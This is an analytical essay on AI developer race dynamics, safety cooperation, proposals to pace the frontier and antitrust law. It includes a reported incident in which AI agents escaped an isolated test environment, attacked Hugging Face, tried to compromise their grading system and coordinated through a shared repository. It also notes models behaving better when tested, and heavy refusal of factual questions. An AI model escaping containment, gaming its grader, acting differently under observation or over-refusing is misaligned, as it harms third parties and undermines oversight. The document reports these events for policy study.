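|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down, and their payoffs are the same. If B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both slowed down.

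Now suppose racing is more dangerous, so that a developer that races alone gets only 6. Each developer then prefers to slow down if the other does, because 8 is more than 6, but still prefers to race if the other races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A can expect 8p + 2(1 − p) from slowing down and 6p + 4(1 − p) from racing. Slowing down is better if p is above one-half.

Verification can have a similar effect even if the danger stays the same. In the earlier example, a developer that secretly races while the other slows down gets 10. If an inspector catches it early enough for the other to start racing too, both get 4. If the probability of being caught is d, the cheat's expected payoff is 10(1 − d) + 4d, or 10 − 6d, which is less than the 8 it would get by slowing down if d is above one-third. Inspection also raises the honest developer's expected payoff against a cheat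 from 2 to 2 + 2d. If d is 0.5, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If d is 0.9, a 6% chance is enough.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate, and each corresponds to a value in this example. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another (a higher p), when they gain more from mutual cooperation (the 8), and when they lose less by cooperating alone (the 2). It also helps if they gain less by exploiting a rival's restraint (the 10) and if the result is worse when nobody cooperates (the 4). Askell and colleagues suggest joint research projects and more outside oversight to bring about these conditions. They also want to correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, since a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are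 racing may start racing in response.

### Safety help that rivals have given each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than its own models with simulated misuse, such as requests for help with planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes.

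Each company learned about faults that its own tests might have missed, and neither had to hand over weights or training methods. As with any comparison of rival models, the results may still have helped the companies improve capabilities a little. The tests also covered only models that customers were already using, so they came too late to prevent a dangerous release.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, involved much more capability. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Axios, the model had found flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all develop their own models. The purpose was defensive, but Anthropic could achieve it only by letting competitors use a model it considered too dangerous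 for general release. All four had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, so the project is weaker evidence of what a developer would do for a rival with no stake in it. OpenAI was not a launch partner.

Reports of accidents give away less. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and some tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* explains that the agents had communicated through a software repository that their separate test environments shared. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published the results of its own investigation. Other developers could use these findings to check whether their own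 test environments shared such a channel. A competitor might also be interested to learn that OpenAI's agents could coordinate in large numbers, but the reports did not show how OpenAI had trained them to do it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also exchange technical signs of distillation campaigns, as described above. Developers have a selfish reason to give this kind of help, because a serious accident at one company could bring regulation or public anger on all of them.

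### From a conditional pause to a common pace

Slowing down sets a developer back much more than publishing a test result does. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It was no longer willing to accept the 2 that the payoff table gives a developer for slowing down alone.

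This policy gives Anthropic a safety reason to refuse capability help, because a rival that used Claude to catch up would end the significant lead that Anthropic requires before it would pause. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and it may seldom have one, because the developer with the best released model has changed often.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government for help. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier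 Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so it was not simply a staff protest against their employers.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing for two reasons that developers should slow down now, though without halting training. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident, but were more capable, could take over computers across the entire internet.

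Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He expects an extra year or two to be far more valuable now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
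3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. For the second, Holland & Knight explain that developers might limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, once a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met a set standard of alignment before going further.

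*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A company can delay one release alone, and OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, but pausing for many months would be much harder.

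The US and Chinese governments, which matter most for the third step, were hostile. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him set the pace. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

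A common limit can favour the leader or its rivals, depending on its form. If the leader is four months ahead and every developer has to halve its speed, the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's present capability, so the lead in time doubles. A checkpoint shortens the lead, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. Rivals who suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its position should prefer checkpoints, as long as the leader can't pass them much faster than everyone else.

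### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic carried out the first step on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

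OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

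Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed that accord with President Trump on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these terms limits how fast a company may improve its models.

Evaluators inside a company can see problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it markets itself as such an evaluator, but the timing of the incident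 supports it, since the agents escaped during OpenAI's internal work, before any public release.

In the payoff example, such evaluators would raise d, the chance of catching a developer that raced in secret. But there is not yet an agreed speed limit for them to check. Developers would also need a common measure of progress. One candidate is OpenAI's proposal, described above, to compare how well pretrained models predict text.

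Congress had not set a limit either. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, might add audits for companies that use AI systems to help build new models, but its sponsor was still rewriting it at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Competition law and agreements between developers

American law treats agreements between competitors much more strictly than decisions a company makes alone. A customer who sues over a refusal to supply usually has to prove that the supplier has monopoly power. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if none of the competitors has a monopoly. Courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects, such as those whose only purpose is to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing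 the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight warn that a court could see an agreement to slow down AI development as a restriction of output, and that good intentions would probably not make it lawful. The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price when bidding for work, and argued that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

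Developers that agree to limit their speed would have a better legal case if the limit were a small part of a real joint project. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, partially protects some joint research, but it would do little for companies whose main purpose was to limit one another's speed. OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with another project could run into the same difficulty, since a deal to carry it out would be an agreement between competitors not to compete.

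Exchanging safety findings is much less risky. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns if the sharing was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that they meant technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack and ways to defend against it, rather than prices, output, costs or business plans. By the same reasoning, developers could probably share incident reports, weaknesses in their models and methods of defence, but they should be more careful about release dates, training budgets and the capabilities of unreleased models. Embedded evaluators make this easier because they can check a company's confidential plans without showing them to its rivals.

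Agreements to slow down could also break European law. The EU's main rule on agreements between companies expressly mentions those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had illegally agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, and it imposed fines of €875 million. Unlike those carmakers, which held back a technology that would have benefited the public, AI developers would say they were holding back a danger. EU law allows an agreement whose benefits outweigh the restriction, but the companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits and that the restriction is necessary.

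Competitors can avoid much of this problem by lobbying for a law that requires them to slow down. American courts generally allow companies to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it has not conspired with anyone. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to control the pace, because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

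### Proposals for an exemption

Amodei wrote in a footnote that some kinds of coordination might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as a narrow waiver for safety work. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. In an earlier attempt, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress was still negotiating the final bill at the start of December.

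Antitrust officials of both parties were sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited frontier developers to discuss any concerns, and his department was considering new guidance.

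The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

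ICLE, a law and economics research centre, has suggested safe harbours, meaning conditions under which the agencies would not normally object to a collaboration. One would cover companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research. It would not help the leading developers, since Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the enterprise market. ICLE's separate proposal for sharing information about cyber threats would be more useful to them.

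Guidance from the antitrust agencies would probably be enough for developers to share safety findings. It would reassure them much less about an agreed slowdown, because private companies and state governments can also sue, and federal guidance does not bind the courts. An antitrust exemption would remove that risk, but it would let the developers choose their own limits and would not bind a company that stayed out. A law that set the limits would avoid both problems.

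Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, but it deals mainly with testing, reporting and outside review. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, and would have to persuade a federal judge. The framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. This partly answers The American Conservative's complaint that such rules would crush new companies, although a fast-growing start-up could still reach the threshold while it was far weaker than Anthropic.

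### Does refusing capability help damage trust?

Rivals may be less willing to cooperate on safety with a developer that refuses to help them build more capable models. Competitors often test a model through its API, so when Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers, it gave them a reason to doubt their results. A rival that has lost access may also suspect that a proposal to slow down is another way to keep it behind.

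A developer that refuses all help also gives up a way to enforce an agreement, because it cannot threaten to withdraw something it never supplied. In the payoff example, a developer caught racing in secret gets 4. If it also lost access to a rival's model, and that access was worth 2, it would get only 2. Cheating would then leave it worse off on average once the chance of detection passed one-quarter, instead of one-third. This is probably the best safety argument for selling model access to competitors, though it holds only if the access does not help them so much that they no longer need it.

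So far, AI developers have kept cooperating on safety despite several refusals to help rivals. Anthropic ended OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in the summer of 2025, and a few weeks later the two companies published their tests of each other's models. They had probably done most of the testing before the cutoff, but either could have withheld the results. Anthropic's exception for safety tests may have helped. In September 2026, Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's proposal, although OpenAI and xAI had each lost access to Claude. Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's help with frontier development only three months earlier.

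However, a company risks little by publicly supporting a proposal, and it gains from learning about a rival's accidents whether or not it trusts that rival. A company that keeps a promise to slow down loses much more if others break theirs, so past refusals to help could matter more for such a promise. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion by saying publicly which kinds of help it refuses to give and by accepting a checkpoint that it would be the first to reach.
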